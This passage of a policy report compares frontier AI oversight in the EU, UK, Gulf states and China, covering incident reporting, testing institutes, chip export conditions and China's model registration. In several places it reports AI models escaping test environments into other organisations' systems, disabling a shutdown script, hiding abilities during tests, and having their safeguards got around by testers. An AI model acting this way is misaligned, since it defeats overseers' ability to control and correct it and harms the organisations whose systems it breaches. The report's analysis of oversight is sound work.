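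Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how AI developers keep people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model in use, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that ignores a request for this information gets a second one and can then be fined.

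By September the Commission had hardened its tone, because OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken out of test environments over the summer and into other organisations' systems. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before mentioned a recall in connection with actual incidents.

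Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are getting technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

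On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open within the month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information". After four months, Europe has not yet used its power to stop a model, whereas Washington, with a worse law, took Fable 5 offline in an evening.

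Some of this slowness comes from following a fair procedure, which the June order lacked. But a procedure designed for fining companies may not be suited to dealing with a dangerous model. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft Commission rules under which six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years. Officials who write such rules are preparing for long cases. Nobody knows how fast they could act if a model were already helping someone make a pathogen.

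The AI Office is also short of staff. Pour Demain, a European think tank, found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A panel of 60 independent experts helps the office with difficult scientific questions but doesn't replace full-time testers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. Until it can, an important part of European supervision will consist of reading company documents carefully.

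### Did the law cover the summer's escapes?

Incident reporting allows the first real comparison of European and American law, because the same case arose under both. The attack on Hugging Face fell below California's reporting threshold, but OpenAI reported it to the EU's AI Office.

OpenAI filed no incident report when its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, or when they turned a German-language website into a makeshift discussion forum, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent researchers revealed the RubyGems incident in September. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm an attempt to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv infers that OpenAI interprets "serious incident" narrowly.

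The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law, so a near miss doesn't qualify. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission has tried to make reporting less frightening by providing a template and giving an assurance that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

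The EU's incident-reporting duty is imperfect, but it came early. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China required incident reports for general-purpose AI. China, which is cut off from advanced chips, therefore had a binding rule before the United States did, regardless of how Chinese officials used it.

The summer's escapes pose a harder legal problem because they happened during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the law covers a model that escapes from a test. Constantin reports that lawyers told Euronews it doesn't. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that an escape could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

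Both sides have some support in the text. The exemption is broad. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase means planned trials and fits an accidental escape badly. But the Act also requires developers to assess risks that come from a model's development, which would make little sense if development were always exempt. The Commission's case looks strongest for a model that the company was already selling in Europe or later sold there, and weak for a research model that it never released. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover the stage at which loss of control may well begin, and legislators would have to amend it.

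### The UK's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its institute, AISI, in November 2023. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, a large team for a government AI tester. The Associated Press's comparison with the American centre implies an annual budget of roughly $80 million. In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about twice its existing annual budget.

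AISI had tested more than 30 leading models by the end of 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, though the effort needed was rising steeply for the best-protected models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use its free testing software, Inspect.

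The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If that pattern holds, a government that keeps a closed model with dangerous hacking skills off the market gains perhaps half a year before anyone can download a similar one, which is enough time to patch a lot of software.

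AISI's testing has visibly changed safeguards, but it does not appear to have delayed a release, and AISI has no power to delay one. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in two products, and that some had led to engineering fixes. The testing also misses weaknesses. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before Amazon's researchers got past them.

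The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. More than two years later, the promised bill has not become law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in mid-November 2026, describe an institute that still depends on companies' goodwill.

Relying on companies' goodwill has some advantages. A company may show a friendly scientist unfinished work that it would hide from an inspector, and AISI could start testing long before Parliament would have agreed on a definition of frontier AI. The European experience so far supports this a little, since the AI Office spent its first months of enforcement asking for documents while AISI was already attacking models to test them.

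AISI's access depends on developers' goodwill, and another government can interrupt it. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. The developers had no dispute with AISI, and nothing suggests that its work was at fault. The US government wanted its agencies to review the models first. During that period, one of the most experienced government testers in the allied states could lawfully have been left without early access to new American models, and no British official could have prevented it.

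Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI rely less on early access to models and help build an industry of certified British testing firms. They also want it to research verification, meaning ways to check what an AI developer or an AI agent has done. Both are worthwhile, and a country that isn't one of the two AI superpowers may be well placed to do the second. But certified firms would also need access to models, so the proposal doesn't solve the original problem.

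Besides funding AISI, the UK government is putting £100 million into a national AI Biosecurity Lab. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*, OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for the lab. This support will make the lab better equipped, but it may also make it less independent and slower to publish findings that embarrass either company.

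### How far Europe's market reaches

These rules and tests are meant for companies based outside the EU and UK, with the partial exception of Mistral. If a case for giving allied states the chips rests partly on good European governance, it matters whether that governance applies to the American data centres where most training happens.

The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they trained it. Developers normally train one model for the whole world, so they have to protect its weights everywhere, because a thief who copies them in Texas also has the model sold in Europe. Tests for biological dangers likewise cover the same model that customers use elsewhere. A company that meets these duties to sell in the EU has therefore also met them for its American customers, even though American law doesn't require all of them. The duties also bind Chinese developers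 that sell in Europe, which chip controls can't achieve.

This works only while a company wants the European market more than it dislikes the rules. In 2024, Meta kept new models that could handle images out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. With fines in the hundreds of millions, a developer might also launch a risky model in the United States first and bring it to Europe once it is sure its paperwork is in order. Europeans would then get a safer product, but the risk of a pandemic or an escaped model would be no lower.

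A recall would have the same limit. It would withdraw a model from European customers but leave it running everywhere else. It would come too late for open-weight models, including many of Mistral's, because users could already have downloaded them. Unlike the June order, a recall would probably not force a worldwide shutdown, because a company can sort its users by continent much more easily than by nationality.

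The US government can also block testing by allied states. The June letter made no general exception for foreign safety testers, so a British or European official who wanted to examine Fable 5 that month would have needed American permission. The AI Act gives the Commission a right to demand access from the company, but without that permission the company would have had to break American law to comply.

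Europe has least influence over models that companies use only in-house. The Act treats purely internal use as outside the market in most cases, and a developer that never intends to sell a model in Europe has no obvious duty to disclose it to the EU. The EU gets early notice of models meant for sale, and its questions about containment may improve how companies run all their tests. But an American company could lawfully train a model to speed up its own research and keep it in its own data centres for a year without showing it to any European official. AISI might see it if the company and the White House both agreed.

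## The Gulf states as hosts of frontier compute

Some of the data centres that American AI companies will use in the next few years are being built in the Persian Gulf. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have plenty of energy and money, and since May 2025 Washington has agreed to send both chips that it refuses to sell to China. Neither appears to have a binding law on frontier AI. Their agreements with Washington show what it asks for when it supplies a state outside its usual circle of allies.

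### Chips and power, promised and delivered

The U.S. and UAE governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi during President Trump's visit in May 2025, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW), starting with 1 GW. G42, an AI company with close ties to the Emirati state, would build it and run it with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), the UAE's ambassador to Washington set a first target of 200 megawatts (MW) in 2026. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* has since put the 2026 figure at 500 MW. The lower figure was closer, as builders have finished two buildings for the first 200 MW, 4% of the planned total. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US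 AI campus* reports that the site is now entering commissioning, the testing before normal service.

The chips also came more slowly than the announcements suggested. In 2025 Washington at first approved exports only to American companies operating in the UAE, after the Emiratis agreed to invest in the United States in return, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. By November 2025 Microsoft had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the country and licences for the equivalent of another 60,400. It is using those licences for the much faster GB300, so the actual number of chips they cover is far smaller.

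In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The UAE Embassy says a first batch of Nvidia chips had arrived by May 2026 but does not say how many.

Saudi Arabia's plans are further from delivery. On the day of the approval, according to Business Recorder, Humain said it intended to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times as many as Washington had just authorised. By September 2026 Humain had some AMD chips serving customers, and its joint venture with AMD and Cisco was aiming for up to 1 GW of capacity by 2030 (Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026)). Humain and DataVolt have also begun building the first 100 MW of a 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and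 DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).

In October Humain announced another 84 MW of Nvidia systems, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Two state loans that Humain signed in November, described in Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), give a better idea of the pace. One provides up to $293 million for chips drawing about 25 MW, and the other up to $373 million for grid connections that could eventually serve 1 GW.

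The October plan gives a rough conversion between megawatts and chip counts. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts the plan at about 27,000 chips, or 3.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, G42's 35,000 chips would need about 110 MW, a little over half the capacity of the two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi. The full campus could run about 1.6 million chips.

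Even 35,000 GB300 chips, running at 40% of full speed, could train a model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Each chip performs roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training. Together they would perform almost 9 × 10¹⁹ at full speed, just under the level at which Biden's executive order required companies to report a cluster.

### The conditions and who can enforce them

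On 10 July 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the UAE into a US export category for close partners. Advanced chips still require a licence unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list contains the Emirati government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The rule does not extend this treatment to Saudi Arabia.

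G42 and Core42 lose their places on the list on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. To stay on it without a new application, they have to "become U.S. companies". Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define this phrase. The Emirati government's own approval covers its armed forces and has no expiry date.

The remaining conditions come from a mixture of licences, agreements and company promises.

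| Condition | Where it comes from | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved recipients and users get chips without a licence | The July 2026 rule | BIS |
| The Abu Dhabi campus serves American cloud companies and other approved providers | The May 2025 agreement | Both governments; American operators day to day |
| G42 and Humain meet security and reporting requirements | The November 2025 approvals | BIS |
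| G42 follows American standards on security, export controls and "responsible AI" | A contract with Microsoft | Each company against the other |
| G42 tracks the location and use of its chips | A pilot scheme | Nobody, since G42 takes part by choice |

The Commerce Department's announcement calls the security requirements "rigorous" but doesn't list them. Al Otaiba promised regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* adds that G42's secure facilities screen staff, log activity and separate controlled hardware from other systems. The pilot scheme would go further, using cryptography to show American officials where the chips are and whether unauthorised customers are using them. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE. Most data centres face fewer controls than these, but outsiders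 haven't seen audit results that confirm the promises are being kept.

Limits on Chinese equipment and staff are harder to trace. G42 reportedly agreed to end its dealings with China while preparing for Microsoft's investment in 2024 (ServerNews, *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов*, 2026, a Russian report based largely on The Wall Street Journal). Washington enforces that promise by withholding chips. An earlier export licence required Microsoft to restrict access to its Emirati site by people from countries under an American arms embargo, including China (Verdict). The July rule has no general ban on Chinese equipment or staff, although the usual American restrictions on dangerous users and uses still apply. The November 2026 rule on remote access also makes it harder for Gulf data centres to rent large amounts of compute to Chinese developers.

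BIS has the most leverage before the next shipment. Once the chips are running, it can threaten penalties or refuse further exports, but it can't switch the chips off itself. American companies can shut down the machines they operate, but not the clusters that G42 or the Emirati government runs.

These conditions mainly govern who has the chips, so G42 could pass every check against diversion while training a dangerous model. The published conditions don't require anyone to test models trained on the chips for biological or cyber dangers, or to report that a model has escaped its developer's control. The "responsible AI" clause in Microsoft's contract could cover some of this, but it is a private agreement between two companies.

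### Safety rules at home

The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017, well before most countries, and both Gulf states have published ethical principles for AI. Such principles don't oblige developers to test frontier models. Neither state appears to have a public testing body comparable to Britain's AI Security Institute or a duty to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models. Only the EU and China had such a duty in July 2025, according to the incident-reporting study discussed earlier.

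The Responsible AI Future Foundation, which G42, Microsoft and an Abu Dhabi university founded in 2025, may be the closest the UAE has to a safety institution. It researches and promotes standards but has no evident power over its founders, all of which build or sell AI.

On paper, both states would score badly on most of the eight criteria, but their stopping power is less clear. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both G42 and Abu Dhabi's council on AI. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain. A ruler who wanted to stop a project at either company could presumably do so quickly. But these rulers also want the projects to succeed, and no independent regulator or elected parliament can overrule them if they ignore a warning.

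Two Emirati developers, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (a state research centre in Abu Dhabi), joined the voluntary Seoul commitments in 2024, promising to publish safety frameworks. G42's framework, published in February 2025, covers biological threats and offensive cyber operations, and calls for stronger safeguards and security as models become more capable. The institute does not appear to have published one. Humain did not exist when companies signed in Seoul.

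### Emirati models and their Chinese base

The Technology Innovation Institute makes Falcon, a family of open-weight models. The better-known recent model is K2 Think, which Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released with G42 in September 2025. Its developers built it by further training a Qwen model from China's Alibaba to reason through problems. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite this choice as evidence that American restrictions push countries towards Chinese open models. A second version, released in January 2026, uses a base model that the university trained itself.

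Developers who build on another company's weights also inherit whatever knowledge those weights contain. If Alibaba left dangerous biology in its training data, the Emirati developers would have had to find and remove that knowledge from the model, and further training can weaken the original safeguards. But anyone could download the same Qwen model, so K2 Think probably added little catastrophic risk. None of the Emirati models is at the frontier, so G42 has not yet had to apply its framework to a very difficult case.

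For now, the American models in Gulf data centres matter more. Microsoft uses its chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Laws such as California's apply to those developers wherever their servers are. But hosting the servers in Abu Dhabi puts valuable hardware, and possibly model weights, inside a country whose government controls the land, the power supply and the police.

### War damage in the Emirates

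In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states hosting American forces. The attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and their services were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate, OpenAI's project on the Abu Dhabi campus, as a target and showed it on a map beside an air base used by American aircraft. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that planners now want to replace the single campus with smaller sites around the country. They are considering underground facilities, air defences and, for the most sensitive military work, data centres inside mountains. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan.

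The danger in a strike on a data centre is what might happen to the chips and weights in the confusion afterwards, when guards and engineers may have left. Losing the data centre would be expensive, but not a catastrophe of the kind considered here. Spreading the compute out would limit the damage from any one strike, but inspectors would then have more buildings to visit, some of them inside military sites. Protecting the hardware from Iran could therefore make it harder for Washington to see how people use it.

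### Surveillance, and the argument about China

Critics also worry that advanced AI would strengthen government surveillance in both countries, which are autocracies. G42's history gives some grounds for this. In December 2019 Google and Apple removed ToTok, a messaging app linked to the company, from their app stores, and days later The New York Times reported that the Emirati government used it for spying. The app's makers denied it. The July rule lets Emirati government agencies buy advanced chips without a licence, so American operators can't safeguard against misuse by those agencies.

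American lawmakers have also asked about G42's past links to the Chinese state and military. The company's defenders say it has broken with China and submitted to unusually close American supervision. The UAE Embassy quotes Al Otaiba as saying of American technology, "We are not hedging." G42 did give something up in the reported break, and the tracking scheme could make diversion harder if it works as described. But smuggling is only one way for China to benefit, and outsiders can't easily know what a state-backed company shares in private.

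Supporters add that if Washington refused to sell, the Gulf would turn to China. Huawei has reportedly tried to sell its AI chips to the UAE, but Chinese chipmakers would struggle to fill a 5 GW campus when developers in China already complain of a chip shortage. The argument is stronger for models, which cost nothing to copy. However, G42 helped build K2 Think on Qwen while it was seeking American chips, so an American partnership doesn't keep Chinese models out.

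### What Washington rewarded

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the July upgrade by citing the UAE's defence partnership with the United States and its support for American interests, including in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. It also cites the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion and to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American infrastructure. It does not mention testing models, publishing safety frameworks or reporting incidents. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) had already described the November 2025 approvals as part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy".

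Those approvals give a rough indication of whether safety commitments affected chip access. G42 had signed the Seoul commitments and published a safety framework, while Humain was a few months old and had done neither. Both were allowed to buy the same number of chips. Officials may have weighed G42's framework in private, but it made no difference to the allowance. The UAE pulled ahead of Saudi Arabia only after the war with Iran.

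Financial ties to Trump's family may also have influenced the July rule, which provides for favourable review of chip exports involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company linked to the family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the decision. ServerNews reports that investors including Emiratis also planned to put $500 million into the same company, World Liberty Financial. None of this proves that the money influenced the rule, but a published safety standard for recipients would make that suspicion easier to dismiss.

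Chip access in the Gulf has therefore followed alignment with Washington and promises to keep the hardware away from China. Those promises help with security but do almost nothing for the other seven criteria. Washington could ask for more when a company applies to join the approved list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on an application, after consulting the State Department and the national security adviser. BIS already considers the applicant's record on export compliance, and it could also ask for dangerous-capability tests and incident reports.

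## China: content rules, registration and growing attention to loss of control

China has binding AI rules, which the Gulf states lack. A Chinese company can't open a chatbot to the public until it has registered the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and the CAC can refuse. No law in the United States, the EU or the UK requires such approval. But the CAC mainly checks for forbidden content. Chinese officials have addressed biological weapons and loss of control mostly in non-binding documents, though these became much more specific in 2025 and 2026.

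### Which services have to register

The legal basis is the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its details with the CAC. Officials read this vague criterion broadly, so almost every public chatbot registers. An app that only connects to an already registered model goes through a simpler local procedure.

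The measures exempt organisations that build or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A company can therefore train a model and use it for its own research without registering it. European law has much the same gap.

A company that only publishes a model's weights also seems to fall outside the measures, since a downloadable file is not a service. The leading Chinese developers also run chatbots, so the CAC sees some version of most of their models, but the measures don't require them to wait for its approval before uploading the weights. Two legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess open models or track their spread, and they propose a permanent centre to do both. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, features their paper in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*.

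Beijing could probably stop an open release anyway by pressuring the company. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider releasing them an unacceptable risk.

### What the CAC tests

Registration works roughly like this:

1. The company tests its model against a national standard, or hires someone else to do so, and writes an assessment report.
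2. It sends the report to the CAC's provincial office, along with its list of blocked keywords, its bank of test questions and information about its training data.
3. The provincial office tries out the model itself and passes the file to the CAC in Beijing.
4. If the CAC is satisfied, it adds the service to a public list and the company can launch.

A company that fails gets no registration number, but it can retrain the model or add filters and apply again. After launch, regulators can order corrections, and they can suspend a service if the company refuses or the breach is serious.

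The current standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but following it is the normal way to pass. It lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", which include calls to overthrow the state, separatism and damage to the national image, as well as terrorism and pornography. The other four groups cover discrimination, commercial offences, individual rights and unreliable answers in specialised uses such as medical advice.

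The first group, political and moral content, accounts for eight of the 31 risks on the list, or about a quarter. It accounts for nearly half of the test of what a model refuses to answer, which covers only the 17 risks in the first two groups. None of the 31 risks is specifically about designing a weapon of mass destruction, hacking or escaping human control. The standard's 2024 forerunner told developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but set no test for any of this.

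To pass, a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000 or more test questions. It must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of the harmless ones. Anthropic had no published pass marks like these to meet in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline.

These pass marks suit offensive content much better than catastrophic risk, because a censor can tolerate an occasional bad answer, while a terrorist may need only one. If a model refuses a dangerous biology question 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 14 times has about a 51% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95¹⁴). The tests also examine the service with its filters on, so they reveal little about what the model could do without them.

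The CAC also has many models to review, with at least 700 registered by the end of 2025, or about 25 a month since August 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute tested only slightly more than 25 models in about two years. The CAC knows about far more models than the British testers do, but it is unlikely to have studied many of them as closely.

### Labels, ethics committees and enforcement

Much of the enforcement in 2026 concerned labels. Since September 2025, companies have had to mark AI-generated content with a visible notice and hidden data in the file. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's tougher enforcement to these rules and to new ones for particular sectors. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI. Both belong to ByteDance, so the CAC is evidently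 willing to act against one of the country's largest technology companies. But labels address deepfakes and fraud, and no published case appears to concern a model's dangerous capabilities.

A new rule extends oversight further into AI research. On 2 April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other bodies told universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which must review projects before they proceed. The draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that phrase, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by outside experts.

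Because this review comes before the work starts, it could cover internal models that never go through registration. Its effect depends largely on supporting standards that Chinese institutes were still planning in the spring. The first reviewers usually work for the developer or for a centre the developer has chosen. By August MIIT was organising ethics reviews in several cities, according to the Xinhua report *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

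The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the new passage as mainly a policy signal that creates no binding obligations for AI developers.

Chinese regulators can move quickly when they want a binding rule. They published a draft on AI companions in December 2025, and the final version, which bans virtual partners for minors, took effect in July 2026. After practical objections, they dropped a requirement that a person take over the conversation in emergencies, such as when a user has suicidal thoughts. They have not written a comparable rule for models that could help make a weapon.

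### Loss of control enters official policy

China addresses catastrophic risk mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has published each September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. In the first version, the drafters could not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control (Reuters, in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026)).

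Version 2.0, from September 2025, covered misuse in more detail. The drafters warned that people could lose control over "knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, as quoted in English in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). They told developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training. To guard against loss of control over AI, they wanted people to keep the final decision and suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. They recognised that criminals could more easily turn open models into "malicious models", but proposed only better assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

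The CAC released TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. Its preface says that models have begun to improve themselves. It describes a "self-accelerating trend", in the translation used in Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), and says that people should watch whether the speed and direction of AI development escape human control. It also calls for research into common guidelines on catastrophic risks.

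The drafters have evidently followed the foreign evidence, citing reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to get a better score. They now acknowledge that users can strip the safeguards out of open models and that a developer can't repair every copy. They also criticise closed models, because a single company designs the safeguards and outsiders can hardly audit them.

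The same document makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority". It also lists foreign export controls among the safety risks, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. The Chinese drafters therefore see danger in a policy that its American supporters defend as a safety measure. That view suits Chinese industry but will make it harder to agree with Beijing on what safety means.

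None of this is law. In a state television interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law professor, called version 3.0 a guide, but said regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States would. They had some reason to, since TC260 published a draft plan for the necessary standards four months after version 1.0, and standards on labelling took effect in 2025. But two years after version 1.0, the framework does not appear to have led to a binding test for weapons knowledge or loss of control.

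### Warnings and plans in 2026

Chinese leaders gave loss of control more attention during 2026. In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers should be able to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. In July President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". Concordia AI reported in a 10 September headline in *AI Safety in China* that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the dangers of combining AI with biology.

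Three days later the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Such a warning may do little to make China more cautious about its own AI, because the obvious response to a rival's hacking model is to build another.

In November an official at China's economic planning agency said that it was preparing safety standards for AI systems from development to deployment, along with legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. These plans would go well beyond the present system. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of reports by Bloomberg and others, names DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as companies likely to fall under the rules. Standards that apply during development could close the gap for internal models, but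 they are still only planned, and the reports give neither a text nor a starting date.

China has no general AI law either, though scholars have written several drafts. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants developers to monitor their models and prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures. A rival draft from Nanjing University is only 13 pages long and leaves the details to later regulations. In April two articles in state media argued against a single AI law, one on the grounds that "conditions are not ripe". In August a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into AI legislation, but it is still some way from having a bill.

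### The testing bodies

Several state-linked bodies in China test models or write the tests, but none can block a release. The best known abroad is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which leading Chinese institutions launched at the French AI summit in February 2025 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). They presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, but it is a coalition of existing organisations and has mainly represented Chinese researchers internationally. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its creation "a pivotal moment" but see substantial challenges for it at home. Geopolitechs, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, expects a new world AI organisation promoted by Beijing to take over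 CnAISDA's international role.

Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, does technical safety work, including a monitor that flags unsafe behaviour by AI agents and explains how it arose. It also has growing influence over the rules. Its director, Zhou Bowen, has chaired TC260's new working group on AI safety since March 2026, and at the first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". In May the group discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). TC260's published priorities for 2026 include agents and safeguards but don't mention biological or chemical weapons.

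The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, has the most relevant tests, judging by their stated scope. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its AI Safety Benchmark. Its published results are much narrower. In 2025 they covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, and the first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. CAICT has usually withheld the names of the models, so customers can't tell which ones did badly. Companies register to take part, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

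In July, another institute under MIIT began recruiting companies and experts for its own benchmark, saying that existing frameworks fell short. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the benchmark's six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the registration standard. If the risks are also the same, the new benchmark will again leave out biological weapons and loss of control.

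The CAC and other regulators hold the power to refuse or suspend a public service, and they don't have to follow these testers' advice. In September, an official at the CAC's technical centre admitted that routine testing of safeguards still had gaps that urgently needed filling, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report on the new framework.

### Two readings of the registration system

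Optimists think China could easily extend its system. Officials could screen for dangerous capabilities by adding a test to the registration standard, without waiting for a new law. They may also be more willing to hold models back than outsiders assume. Schaefer, in *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, refers to Beijing's "willingness to slow model releases", which she attributes to its plans for a decade-long technology race.

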